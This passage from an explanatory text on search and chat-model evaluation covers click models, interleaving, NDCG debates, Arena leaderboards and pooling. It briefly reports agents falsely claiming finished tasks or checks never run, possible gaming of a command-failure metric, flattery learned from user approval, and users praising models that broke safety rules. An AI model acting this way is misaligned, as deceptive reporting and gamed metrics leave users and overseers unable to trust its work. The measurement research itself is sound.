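| User browsing model | 0.77 | 1.295 | 1.295 |
| Dynamic Bayesian network | 0.67 | 1.297 | 1.304 |
| Neural click model | 0.67 | 1.295 | 1.307 |
| True behaviour of the simulated users | 1.00 | 1.267 | 1.261 |

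Plain click rate had the best NDCG of the five and by far the worst predictions once the order changed. The neural model had tied for best on familiar rankings but fell behind the simplest propensity model on reordered ones. The team also used each model to search for the ranking that would attract the most clicks. The more flexible models sometimes did no better than sorting by estimated relevance, because a search over many rankings tends to find the ones whose clicks the model most overestimates.

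These results come from simulations and depend on how the team built the simulated users. But the basic problem applies to any attempt to learn what behaviour means from old logs. It would be worse in chat, where a new model replaces every answer instead of rearranging familiar documents.

### Signals beyond the click

Search companies added other signals because a click shows little about what happened next. One is dwell time, which is how long the user stays on a page before returning to the results. A common convention is to treat a stay of 30 seconds or more as a sign of satisfaction. This is crude, because a reader needs only five seconds to find "four days" on the agency's page and might spend five minutes on the recipe blog looking for a number that isn't there.

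Users also rewrite their queries. Someone who searches for "rice fridge" and then "how long is cooked rice safe in fridge" probably didn't get what they needed the first time. If they then search for "can you freeze cooked rice", they may have found the answer and moved on to their next question. Evaluators have to use the wording to distinguish these cases, because the number of queries can also rise when the engine gets worse, as happened at Bing after a bug.

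A user who clicks on nothing may have found the answer on the results page itself, which Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) called good abandonment in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*. Search engines had long treated searches without a click as failures. The paper examined abandoned queries from three countries and judged which ones a results page could have answered. These made up a significant share, and the share was higher on phones than on computers in every country. The method identifies searches that might have ended well, but it can't confirm that any particular user left satisfied.

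Good abandonment is a particular problem for the cascade model. If the agency's snippet reads "use within four days", many of the 240 people who clicked on nothing may have left with the right answer. The model would count them as having looked at all three results and rejected them, so a clearer snippet would make the agency's page look worse.

### Comparing two rankers inside one list

Interleaving avoids much of this modelling because it measures only which of two rankers users prefer. The engine mixes both rankers' results into a single list and checks whose results get more clicks. In the team-draft version, the rankers take turns adding their highest result that isn't already in the list, and a coin toss decides who goes first in each round.

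Suppose ranker A's order is agency, blog, forum and ranker B's is forum, agency, magazine. A wins the first coin toss and adds the agency's page, then B adds the forum thread. B wins the second toss. The agency's page is already there, so B adds the magazine, and A adds the blog. The user sees agency, forum, magazine, blog. If the user clicks on the forum thread, B wins that search. Each ranker is equally likely to pick first, so position bias evens out over many searches and nobody has to estimate it.

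An ordinary A/B test, which gives half the users one ranker and half the other and compares their overall click rates, needs far more data. If people click on something in 60% of searches, and a new ranker raises that to 60.6% by being noticeably better in a few searches, detecting the change at the usual standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power) takes about 209,000 searches. In an interleaved list, those few searches might give the new ranker 52% of the clicks. Detecting that takes about 4,900 clicks, or about 8,000 searches if 60% of them get a click. Interleaving needs fewer searches because the same person, with the same need, chooses between the two rankers, so differences among people and queries largely cancel.

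In *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?*, Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims (2008) deliberately degraded the rankings of a search engine for scientific papers, so they knew which version was better. None of the eight absolute measures they tried, such as clicks per query and abandonment rate, reliably identified the better version with the traffic they had. Interleaving, which mixes results from two rankers into one list and compares the clicks each ranker's results get, did identify it reliably. In 2017, engineers at Netflix reported that interleaving needed less than a hundredth as many subscribers as their most sensitive A/B measure. However, interleaving only shows which ranker users prefer. Two bad rankers can split the clicks evenly, and a ranker that picks pages with catchier titles can win.

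The closest equivalent to interleaving in chat is an Arena battle, in which one person also compares two systems on one request. But Arena visitors know they are being asked for a verdict, whereas people who see an interleaved list are just searching. An evaluator could not hide the comparison by alternating sentences from two answers, because sentences depend on the ones before them. A mixture of the two rice answers would advise the reader both to keep rice for six days and to throw it out after three. Evaluators can still interleave the list of sources that a chat model cites, but this compares the sources and not the answer.

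### What users leave behind in a chat

Clicks are very rare in chat, according to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). Some answers contain links, but users seldom follow them, and it is unclear what a click means when they do. Only 1–3% of users give a thumbs up or down. Those users may differ from the rest, and training on their approval can produce models that flatter.

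A second obstacle is that evidence from chats is hard to pool. A post on softwaredoug, a search engineer's blog, describes how shops learn from thousands of people searching for "red shoes": although each click is weak evidence, the totals show which pair people prefer. Chat questions are long and often unique, so the post suggests grouping them by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. On one such measure, "What is the best restaurant in Charlottesville VA?" has a similarity of 0.989 to the same question with "great restaurants", and of 0.951 to one about kid-friendly restaurants. The first pair should share evidence and the second shouldn't, so the cutoff has to fall between two close scores. Pooling is also difficult because people who ask exactly the same question get different answers.

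Chang and colleagues looked for a substitute in how people read. They had 59 paid workers question chat models about Wikipedia topics while software recorded their mouse movements and, through a webcam, roughly where they were looking. In 695 of the tasks, two answers appeared side by side and the worker chose one. Workers paid most attention to the early part of an answer and moved through the left answer faster than the right one. Some barely read the answers. This supports the suspicion that people often vote after reading only part of the answers, although webcam tracking is imprecise and the workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each task.

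The recordings also helped to predict the workers' choices. Models that had only the text of the question and answers were right about 55% of the time, and a model that also used the reading data was right 64% of the time. Mouse data contributed more than gaze data, which is useful because any website can record mouse movements. The method still predicts a preference, and the workers were poorly placed to notice errors because the researchers chose topics that people had heard of but didn't know well.

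Copying and downloading look like stronger evidence, since people seldom save text they have no use for, but how often people do either depends on the task. The benchmark *MemoryBench* (2025) simulates users who copy long answers four times as often as they "like" them and never copy short ones, on the reasoning that people simply read a short answer. These rates are assumptions, but they illustrate why a raw copy rate would favour models that write long answers.

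Downloads are an unreliable sign of success in Arena's Agent Mode, where a model carries out a multi-step job using tools such as web search and a command line. Arena counted more than 50,000 downloads there in a week with 128,244 sessions. Arena (2026) explains in its help pages that it added one way of downloading files as a workaround for sessions that have become unusable, so a download can follow a crash as well as a success. It also says that visitors who connect a code repository get their files through it instead, so some successful sessions produce no download.

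### Reading the next message

Most of the evidence about quality in a chat log is in what the user types after a response. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Their categories were praise, no feedback and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error with a correction, and asking for something missing. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise.

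*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that seem to contradict this. In 2,155 conversations from 1,058 paid participants, only 2.9% of user messages retried or revised an earlier request, while 57% extended or built on one. The models in the study were newer and better, which may explain part of the difference. Differing definitions explain another part. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first answer fell short, but the *ThoughtTrace* scheme could class it as an extension. The amount of dissatisfaction an evaluator finds in a log therefore depends on how they class requests like this one.

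Jin and colleagues asked participants to note their reactions privately as they went, so the researchers could see reactions that the messages didn't show. In one conversation, a traveller preparing for a conference got a standard packing and planning checklist and thought it was generic. The traveller didn't complain in the next message and just asked for a more structured breakdown. An evaluator reading only the log would think the traveller was engaged and wanted more.

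*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well dissatisfaction can be detected in 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such an answer. The researchers scored each detector by its precision, the share of flagged messages that followed a marked answer, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Random flagging would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored 26% when it saw only the user's message, and the best small model trained for the task scored 33%. The same small model scored 32% from the chat model's answer alone, so the user's reaction added almost nothing for that detector.

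Some of the hidden cases became easier to find when the detector also had the user's previous message. One user typed a full line in capitals asking for an Instagram bio for a shop, then replied to the result with the single word "SHORTER". The reply alone is brief and lacks context, but the change from the previous message reveals the case. With both messages, one method that looks for unusual cases improved from 20% to 33%. The data set is small and the results varied considerably between random splits, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the overall finding that the signal is weak.

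Even explicit feedback may not reflect the quality of an answer. Liu and colleagues compared WildChat, which contains everyday conversations, with LMSYS, which contains conversations from people testing models on the early Arena. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were the best written on average. In LMSYS they were among the worst, and many came from users who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. An evaluator who counted praise in a model's favour would therefore be right on WildChat but badly wrong on LMSYS.

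Researchers disagree about whether such feedback can improve models. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, both with and without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, training on the rewrites that used the complaints raised one model's score on the short questions of MT-Bench from 6.38 to 6.86. But its score on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed questions, fell from 28.0 to 23.4.

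Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute such results partly to the model judges. They planted errors in good answers, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user instead of only the inactive ones. A small model repaired 78% of the planted errors with simulated feedback and 43% without it. For a large model, the figures were 96% and 86%. When a strong model judge compared the repaired and unrepaired answers in cases that the large model had repaired only with feedback, it chose the repaired answer just 55% of the time.

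On complaints from real conversations, the judge chose the version that addressed the complaint only 34% of the time for the large model. This figure is less reliable because the automatic check behind it agreed only weakly with human checks of whether answers had resolved the complaints. The automatic check also measures whether the new answer did what the user wanted, and users can be wrong. The planted errors are better evidence because the correct answer was known in advance. They suggest that a user's correction can contain information about quality that a model judge would miss.

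### Agent Arena's signals

On June 4, 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard based mostly on behaviour. Each visitor to Agent Mode works with one unnamed model, which the site selects at random, and there are no battles. Arena computes scores from the record of the session, initially using five signals.

| Signal in June 2026 | What it measured | By mid-November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on approve or disapprove for a task | Renamed Task Completion |
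| Praise vs. complaint | Whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages | Kept |
| Steerability | Whether the model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it | Redefined |
| Bash recovery | How many command-line calls it took to recover from an error | Redefined as Bash Reliability |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the model called a tool that doesn't exist | No longer in the main index |

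For each signal, the score is the difference between a model's average outcome and the average if all models were equally likely to get each session. Random selection is what makes this fair. If visitors chose for themselves, programmers might favour one model and novelists another. Under random selection, every model gets a similar mix of people and jobs, so a lasting difference in outcomes must come from the models. (There is an exception. When a response is likely to fail and break the session, the site may switch to another model, and the session then no longer shows how the first one would have coped.)

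The original Steerability score lacked this protection because it used only the turns in which a user corrected the model. When Arena changed the definition on September 30, it explained that frequent mistakes gave a model extra opportunities to score well, whereas getting a task right at the first attempt brought it no credit.

Missing credit is only half of the trouble. Random selection makes all of two models' sessions comparable, but not the subset in which each model made a mistake. Suppose two models each handle 900 easy turns and 100 hard ones, and users correct every mistake:

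| | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes on easy turns | 100 (90 fixed) | 0 |
| Mistakes on hard turns | 50 (20 fixed) | 30 (15 fixed) |
| Share of mistakes fixed (old score) | 73% | 50% |
| Share of turns with no mistake | 85% | 97% |
| Mistakes never fixed | 40 | 15 |

Model Y makes fewer mistakes and is better at fixing the hard ones, but it gets the lower score because all its mistakes are hard to fix. Arena observed that the newest models need correcting less often, so the old score would have underrated the strongest models the most. The new score covers every turn that Arena can judge, and repeated corrections lower it more than a single correction that the model resolves at once.

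The bash signal, named after a common command-line program, had the same fault and some others. The old score counted the turns between a failed command and the next one that worked, so a session without failures contributed nothing. It also counted any later success as a recovery, so an agent could fail to install a package, list the files in a folder, and be scored as having recovered. The rules for spotting failures flagged searches that correctly found nothing, and they missed errors hidden inside chains of commands.

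On October 12, Arena replaced the rules with a model judge that evaluates each command's purpose, its outcome and the cause of any error. The score is now the number of failures per command. An agent that fails on 10 commands in 100 but always succeeds on the next try used to get an excellent score. It now scores worse than an agent that fails once and needs three tries to recover. Many models' scores shifted. An agent no longer has to fail to earn a good score, though it could game the new measure by issuing many trivial commands to lower its failure rate.

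The new Steerability score has a subtler drawback. Under the old definition, a mistake the user didn't notice had no effect on the score, because there was no correction to evaluate. Now uncorrected turns can count in a model's favour, so an unnoticed mistake may count as a success, to the extent that Arena relies on users to point mistakes out. Widening the score to all turns was still the right choice, because a score limited to mistakes can't show which model makes fewer of them. But it means inferring quality from a user's silence, as search engines did in the opposite direction when they treated every search without a click as a failure.

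### Why a contented user proves less in chat

Search researchers learned to treat behaviour as biased evidence, to ask what else could have produced it and to randomise what they could. These lessons also apply to chat. Agent Arena, for example, selects models at random. The click equations are harder to transfer, since they are difficult to adapt even to other layouts of search results. *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (2026) found only one published click model for carousels, the rows of items that users scroll sideways.

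A single chat answer removes the very thing the equations depend on, which is the results that the user passed over. Try the dynamic Bayesian network model on a conversation with one answer. There is nothing to click, so only two quantities remain: the chance s that the answer satisfies the user, and the chance γ that a dissatisfied user tries again. The share of users who leave after the answer is then

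P(leave) = s + (1 − s) × (1 − γ)

If 80% of users leave, the answer may have satisfied 80% of them, with everyone else trying again (s = 0.8, γ = 1). Or it may have satisfied only half, with most of the others giving up (s = 0.5, γ = 0.4). Both cases give 80%, so no amount of data on how many users leave can distinguish them. In a list of results, someone who skips three and clicks on the fourth has shown persistence, which helps to estimate γ. In chat, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as a survey asking a random sample of users whether they got what they wanted.

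Asking users would still measure only how satisfied they feel. A user who reads that rice keeps for six days, when the correct answer is four, has a definite answer and no reason to continue, so the session ends as it would have with the correct answer. It may even end sooner, because the correct answer might have included qualifications that prompted another question. Good abandonment was an exception that search engines had to detect, but leaving without another action is the normal way to finish a chat, and it looks the same whether the answer was true or false.

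Agent work is a partial exception, because failures can show up during the session. A user whose website doesn't load will come back and complain, and a failed command leaves an error message whatever the user thinks. But of the four signals in the main index in November, only Bash Reliability uses evidence that doesn't depend on the user's reaction. An agent that convincingly reports unfinished work as finished could gain on the other three at once. Arena had already seen agents do this in June and called it bluffing.

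In October the company added a separate Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions. One of its three measures, Deceptive Completion, covers agents that claim to have completed a task when they haven't. Arena reports that even leading models sometimes claim to have run checks that they never performed. An evaluator can catch such a claim because the session record lists every command the agent issued. An evaluator can't check the rice answer this way because the log shows only the question, the six-day figure and the user's departure.

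## What NDCG measures and how its choices change the ranking

With assessors' grades, search evaluators don't have to infer quality from users' behaviour, but they still have to combine the grades of many documents into one score for a ranking. A common way to do this is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). The score depends on choices the evaluator makes in advance, and a different choice can change which system wins. Scores built from votes on chat models depend on similar choices, including which models the evaluator compares.

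### From grades to a score

Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, started from two observations. A highly relevant document is worth more to a user than a marginally relevant one, and a document is worth less the further down it comes, because the user is less likely to reach it. The evaluator therefore turns each grade into a number, the gain, and divides it by a discount that grows with rank. Adding up the results as far as some last rank k, the cutoff, gives the discounted cumulative gain:

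DCG = gain(1)/log2(2) + gain(2)/log2(3) + … + gain(k)/log2(k + 1)

The highest possible DCG comes from the ideal ranking, which lists the query's documents from the highest grade to the lowest. (Documents that no assessor judged usually count as irrelevant.) NDCG is the share of that maximum that the system achieved:

NDCG = DCG of the system's ranking / DCG of the ideal ranking

A perfect ranking scores 1. The gain has two common forms. Linear gain is the grade g itself, while exponential gain is 2^g − 1, which turns the grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 1, 3 and 7. If assessors only label documents relevant (1) or not (0), the two forms are identical.

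Suppose one engine answers the rice query with an excellent page and two useless ones, graded (3, 0, 0), and another returns three fairly good pages, graded (2, 2, 2). With exponential gain, the first engine's DCG is 7.00 and the second's is 3 + 3/1.585 + 3/2 = 6.39. With linear gain, the first engine's DCG is 3.00 and the second's is 2 + 2/1.585 + 2/2 = 4.26, so the second engine scores higher.

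Dividing by the ideal score cannot change which engine wins here, because the divisor is the same for both. If these four pages are the only relevant ones, the ideal top three is (3, 2, 2). The first engine then has the higher NDCG with exponential gain (0.67 to 0.62), and the second has the higher NDCG with linear gain (0.81 to 0.57).

The discount and the cutoff can also reverse the result. Järvelin and Kekäläinen's original version, with a logarithm base of 2, counts the first two ranks in full and starts discounting at the third.

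| Gain | Discount | Cutoff | DCG of (3, 0, 0) | DCG of (2, 2, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | log2(rank + 1) | 3 | 7.00 | 6.39 |
| Linear | log2(rank + 1) | 3 | 3.00 | 4.26 |
| Exponential | Original, base 2 | 3 | 7.00 | 7.89 |
| Linear | log2(rank + 1) | 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

These choices also change how real systems rank. Järvelin and Kekäläinen scored five TREC entries, A to E, on 20 topics. Entry E came first without a discount, but D came first with one. A scored slightly higher than C on NDCG (0.292 to 0.287) when every relevant document counted the same, but C scored higher (0.236 to 0.211) when a highly relevant document counted 100 times as much as a marginal one. Most of these differences could be noise, since the only significant NDCG difference was D's lead over A with the 100-to-1 weights. Järvelin and Kekäläinen call the choice of gain values "quite arbitrary"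 and recommend trying several.

### The user behind the formula

Each choice implies an assumption about users. Exponential gain scores one excellent document above two good ones, which suits someone who wants a single complete answer, while linear gain suits someone who collects facts from several pages. Using a cutoff of ten means assuming that nobody looks at the eleventh result.

The discount can be read as the chance that the user looks at a result, which earlier sections called the propensity. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2023) lists the assumptions under which DCG correctly estimates the total reward, such as clicks or likes, that a new ranking would earn. These include the examination hypothesis and the condition that one item's value does not depend on the others. The discount must also match how often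 people look at each rank. A discount of log2(rank + 1) implies that 63% of users look at the second result, 29% at the tenth and 10% at the thousandth. But the students in the 2005 eye-tracking study looked at the top two results almost equally often, and it seems unlikely that one searcher in ten looks at the thousandth result.

Järvelin and Kekäläinen chose a logarithmic discount because it lowers the weight of results gradually as rank increases. They intended the evaluator to set the base of the logarithm, such as 2 for impatient users and 10 for persistent ones. In the version with log2(rank + 1), the base has no effect because changing it multiplies every discount by the same constant, which cancels when the evaluator divides by the ideal score.

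Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, put the user first. In rank-biased precision (RBP), the user looks at the first result, then goes on to each next one with probability p and otherwise stops. If r1, r2 and so on are the documents' gains on a scale from 0 to 1, then

RBP = (1 − p) × (r1 + p × r2 + p² × r3 + …)

Such a user looks at 1/(1 − p) results on average, which is two if p is 0.5 and five if p is 0.8. RBP is the average gain per result examined. In *Parameter Sensitivity in Rank-Biased Precision*, Park and Moffat (2008) count the need to choose p as a drawback. But p describes user behavior, so an evaluator can check it against a log. In the rice example, with exponential gains scaled to 1 for the excellent page and 3/7 for each good one, the excellent page wins if p is below 0.76. The choice between the two engines therefore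 depends on whether users look at more than about four results on average.

The RBP user is equally likely to continue after an excellent page and a useless one. Expected reciprocal rank (ERR), which Chapelle, Metzler and colleagues proposed in 2009, instead uses the cascade idea that people stop when they are satisfied. Let R1 be the chance that the first document satisfies a user who reads it, and so on down the list. Then

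ERR = R1 + (1 − R1) × R2/2 + (1 − R1) × (1 − R2) × R3/3 + …

With a top grade of 3, the usual conversion is R = (2^g − 1)/8, so an excellent page satisfies 87.5% of readers and a good one 37.5%. The first engine scores 0.875 and the second 0.54. The second and third good pages add little, partly because some readers have already stopped. DCG gives those pages the same credit regardless of which pages rank above them.

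### Normalising changes the weight of each query

On one query, DCG and NDCG always put systems in the same order. Averages over several queries can disagree, as in this example with two:

| | DCG on query 1 (ideal 10) | DCG on query 2 (ideal 1) | Mean DCG | Mean NDCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 6 | 0.9 | 3.45 | 0.75 |
| System B | 8 | 0.4 | 4.20 | 0.60 |

System B wins on mean DCG because it finds more in total. System A wins on mean NDCG because that average weights both queries equally, so one unit of gain on the second query counts ten times as much as one on the first.

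Jeunen and colleagues prove that DCG and NDCG always agree on the order of two systems for a single query but can disagree when scores are averaged over queries. They trained 192 recommendation models on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, and found that mean NDCG reversed the order given by mean DCG for about 25% of model pairs. The reversals would disappear if every user had the same number of films to find. Dividing the mean DCG by the mean ideal DCG also gives a score with a maximum of 1, and it keeps the order that DCG gives. In the example above, this yields 0.63 for system A and 0.76 for system B. Järvelin and Kekäläinen drew their curves this way in 2002, although their table of averages normalised each topic first.

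Jeunen and colleagues also compared the metrics with a week of results from a short-video platform. For likes and similar signals on the main feed, the existing ranking's daily average DCG had a correlation of 0.98 with reward per session, while its NDCG had a correlation of −0.91. They explain that a long session with ten likes among 1,000 videos can have a high DCG but a low NDCG, because its ranking is far from ideal. A correlation over a week of daily averages is weak evidence, and it doesn't show which ranker would score higher on NDCG. When the team compared the old ranking with a better one, the better one scored higher on both metrics in all 20 comparisons (four signals on each of five days), though DCG was usually more sensitive. The comparisons all came from one experiment, so they are not independent tests.

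Whether normalising is a mistake depends on what the average should predict. A video platform wants more likes in total, so DCG is the natural choice. A search engine may care as much about someone looking for a tax office's login page, where only one result will do, as about someone with ten good pages to find. Normalising then makes sense because it gives the two queries equal weight. A different objection, from Moffat (2022) in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, is that normalising implies users value a relevant document more when few exist, although they can't know how many there are.

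### The dispute over averaging

A grade of 2 is better than a grade of 1, but the labels do not show by how much. Such a scale is ordinal, so any renumbering that preserves the order is equally valid. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) argue that an average only makes sense on an interval scale, that most search measures are not on one, and that decades of published comparisons may therefore be questionable.

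They criticise reciprocal rank, among other measures. It is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, so the score drops by 0.5 when that result moves from first place to second, and by another 0.5 when it disappears from the list. They propose listing every score that a measure can produce for lists of a given length and spacing those scores evenly. On TREC data, this changed an average of 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly.

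Moffat replied that academic ranks are ordinal too, but each has a salary, and nobody objects to averaging salaries because they are real amounts of money. Similarly, an evaluator may average the scores of rankings if those scores reflect how useful people find the rankings. Reciprocal rank is right for users if they mind the only good result dropping from first place to second as much as they mind it dropping from second place to not appearing at all.

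Even spacing is an assumption too. With a cutoff of three and labels of relevant or not, a list whose only relevant result is third has an NDCG of 0.235. Moving that result up to second raises the score to 0.296. After the conversion to even spacing, that small move adds as much to the score as putting a relevant result third in a list that had none.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr replied in *Response to Moffat's Comment* (2022) that Moffat had missed their central criterion, meaningfulness. A conclusion is meaningful if its truth does not change under any permitted renumbering of the scale. *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023) continued the debate and again defended reciprocal rank.

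Linear and exponential gain both preserve the order of the grades, yet they pick opposite winners between the two rice engines. So if the grades are only ordinal, neither engine is better in Ferrante and colleagues' sense. On Moffat's view, the evaluator can pick a winner, but only if they can show that an excellent page is worth, say, 7/3 as much as a good one to real users. An evaluator without such evidence should at least report both results.

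### Whether people prefer the higher score

Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, looked for evidence of this kind. They picked 79 pairs of rankings for 30 topics from 19 sets of results submitted to TREC. The rankings in each pair were close in quality, with equal numbers of relevant documents in the top ten. Workers recruited online saw the two lists side by side, with a description of what the searcher wanted, and could choose either list, call them equally good, or reject both. About one comparison in five was a trap that paired a sensible list with results for an unrelated topic. The team excluded the 46 workers who failed a trap and kept the other 296.

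People tended to prefer the rankings that scored higher, though they judged titles and snippets rather than the pages themselves. Among the conventional measures, NDCG and ERR matched their preferences better than reciprocal rank or precision at ten. This is good evidence for giving more credit to results near the top. It doesn't help choose between linear and exponential gain, because TREC's assessors had labelled the documents only as relevant or not relevant.

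Earlier experiments had often found no link between a search engine's metric scores and its users' success. In one, which Sanderson and colleagues describe, Smith and Kantor gave some searchers a version of a web search engine that showed results starting from the 300th. Those searchers found about as many relevant items as the others, apparently because they ran more searches. Search metrics may therefore be better at predicting which list people would choose than whether they eventually find what they need. *Predicting User Preferences* (Sirotkin, 2011) found that counting more results per query can make a metric worse at predicting which results users prefer.

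### Votes have no ideal ranking

Sanderson and colleagues used votes between two lists to check a score calculated from labels, whereas Arena calculates its score from the votes themselves. The best possible answer to an open-ended prompt can't be calculated by sorting judged documents, so a Bradley-Terry score has no equivalent to an NDCG of 1. It also has no upper limit, because a model that won every battle would have an infinite fitted strength, even if its answers were only slightly better than bad ones.

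The choice of prompts affects the score, much as the choice of queries does in search. Suppose model X wins 70% of its battles with model Y on coding prompts and 40% on writing prompts. If half the prompts are about coding and the rest are about writing, X wins 55% of the battles, but the same two models produce a 46% win rate for X if only a fifth are about coding.

The choice of opponents also affects the ranking. Suppose X beats Y in 45% of their battles, but X beats a third model, Z, 90% of the time, while Y beats Z only 60% of the time. If each pair meets 100 times, X wins 135 battles and Y wins 115, and the Bradley-Terry fit puts X first. If X and Y meet 1,000 times and each meets Z only 50 times, Y has 580 wins to X's 495 and comes first. One strength per model cannot reproduce all three percentages, so the fit gives the most weight to the pair with the most battles.

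Weighting pairs of models raises the same problem as normalising across queries in NDCG. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the leaderboard, includes a reweighting feature meant to treat models with fewer battles fairly. Any such weighting determines which comparisons matter most, and we cannot tell from the votes which weighting is right.

### One opponent for every model

The number of model pairs grows quickly as models are added, so the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval have a model judge compare each model's answers with those of one fixed opponent, called the anchor. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly and there were unlimited prompts, any anchor would produce the same order. With a limited number of prompts, a very strong or weak anchor makes differences between models harder to detect. For example, two models 0.2 apart in strength win 52.5% and 47.5% of the time against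 an anchor halfway between them, but 5.2% and 4.3% against one 3 units above that midpoint. The second difference is smaller, so detecting it takes about five and a half times as many prompts.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues measured the effect in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), using 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. Five model judges compared every pair of models, making 173,250 judgments each. The researchers then ranked the models again using only the comparisons with one anchor, trying each model as the anchor in turn. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives some results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The human ranking comes from Arena's scores.

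| Anchor | Agreement with the all-pairs ranking | Agreement with the human ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |

The strongest of the 22 models, OpenAI's o3, was the worst anchor by both measures. With o3 as the anchor, about 91% of pairs were in the same order as in the all-pairs ranking, compared with 98% for the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, so its results on those prompts are of little use for comparing the others. The weakest models were also poor anchors.

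Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 61% of prompts were informative with the best anchor and 45% with o3. To detect that one model is better on 55% of informative prompts, at a 5% significance level and 80% power, an evaluator needs 617 informative prompts. Getting that many takes about 1,010 prompts with the best anchor and 1,370 with o3, so the benchmark's 750 are too few with either anchor.

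The figures for human agreement are harder to interpret. The all-pairs ranking's agreement with humans was only 0.495, so some anchors appear to beat the full comparison they approximate, probably partly by luck. The team also concludes that the anchor matters about as much as the judge. Changing the judge moved the all-pairs ranking's agreement with humans by up to 0.18, while changing the anchor moved agreement by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. But the team tried 22 anchors and only five judges, and the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of options.

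They advise against using an anchor when comparing three models or fewer, since comparing all pairs then takes no more comparisons. For a longer leaderboard, they recommend using a middling model as the anchor and reporting how many prompts were informative. The evaluator also has to replace the anchor as models improve, because a middling model becomes weak relative to newer ones. The ideal ranking in NDCG doesn't need to be replaced in this way, because the assessors' labels stay the same.

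### Choices that a chat evaluator can state and test

An evaluator of chat models can describe voters as explicitly as RBP describes searchers, by stating where the prompts come from, how much of each answer people are assumed to read, and whether each vote, prompt or user gets equal weight. Someone choosing a model for a law firm could then see when a ranking mostly reflects performance on coding prompts rather than legal work.

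The sensitivity tests that Järvelin and Kekäläinen recommended also apply to chat models. An evaluator can refit the scores with another mix of prompts, another anchor or another treatment of ties, and see which models change places. With stored votes, much of this takes only computing time. If two models swap under reasonable alternatives, the evaluator should report that their order depends on the choice.

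NDCG divides a ranking's score by the best possible score, but this doesn't carry over to chat models because open-ended prompts have no ideal ranking. A win rate against an anchor model also runs from 0 to 1, but it only measures how often a model beats the anchor, whose answers may be wrong. If the anchor says cooked rice keeps for six days, a model can win every comparison by saying five, which is still too long. To tie the maximum score to a fixed standard, someone has to write a reference answer or a rubric. A rubric might require the answer to say four days at most and warn that spoiled rice may not smell. The score then measures how much of that standard the answer meets, so an answer gets no credit for adding something useful that the standard leaves out.

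## Reusable judgments and newly generated text

Writing a reference answer or a rubric takes an expert's time, so evaluators want to use each one for as many systems as possible. Search evaluators already reuse relevance judgments this way. A search engine built twenty years after the judgments were made needs few new ones if it mostly returns documents that have already been judged. Chat models generate new text for each answer, so their evaluators have had to find something other than whole texts to judge.

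### How pooling works

The eighth TREC, in 1999, used pooling on a large scale. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) gives the figures. Research groups submitted 129 runs, each containing one system's ranked lists for all 50 topics. For each topic, the organisers merged the top 100 documents from 71 of the runs into one pool and removed duplicates. The pools held between 1,046 and 2,992 documents. Assessors made 86,830 judgments and found 4,728 relevant documents. Documents outside a topic's pool, on average more than 99% of the collection of about 525,000, counted as not relevant.

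Treating unread documents as irrelevant is safe only if the systems in the pool together find most of the relevant documents. For example, engines A and B contribute their top three results for the rice query. The assessor marks the agency's page and a magazine article relevant (a gain of 1) and the others not relevant. A later engine, C, ranks a university's page first. That page answers the question, but neither A nor B returned it.

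| Engine | Results in order | DCG with stored judgments | DCG once someone judges the new page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Agency, blog, forum | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | Agency, magazine, forum | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| C | University, agency, magazine | 1.13 | 2.13 |

C is the best of the three, but the stored judgments place it behind B because its top result counts as zero.

### The leave-one-out test

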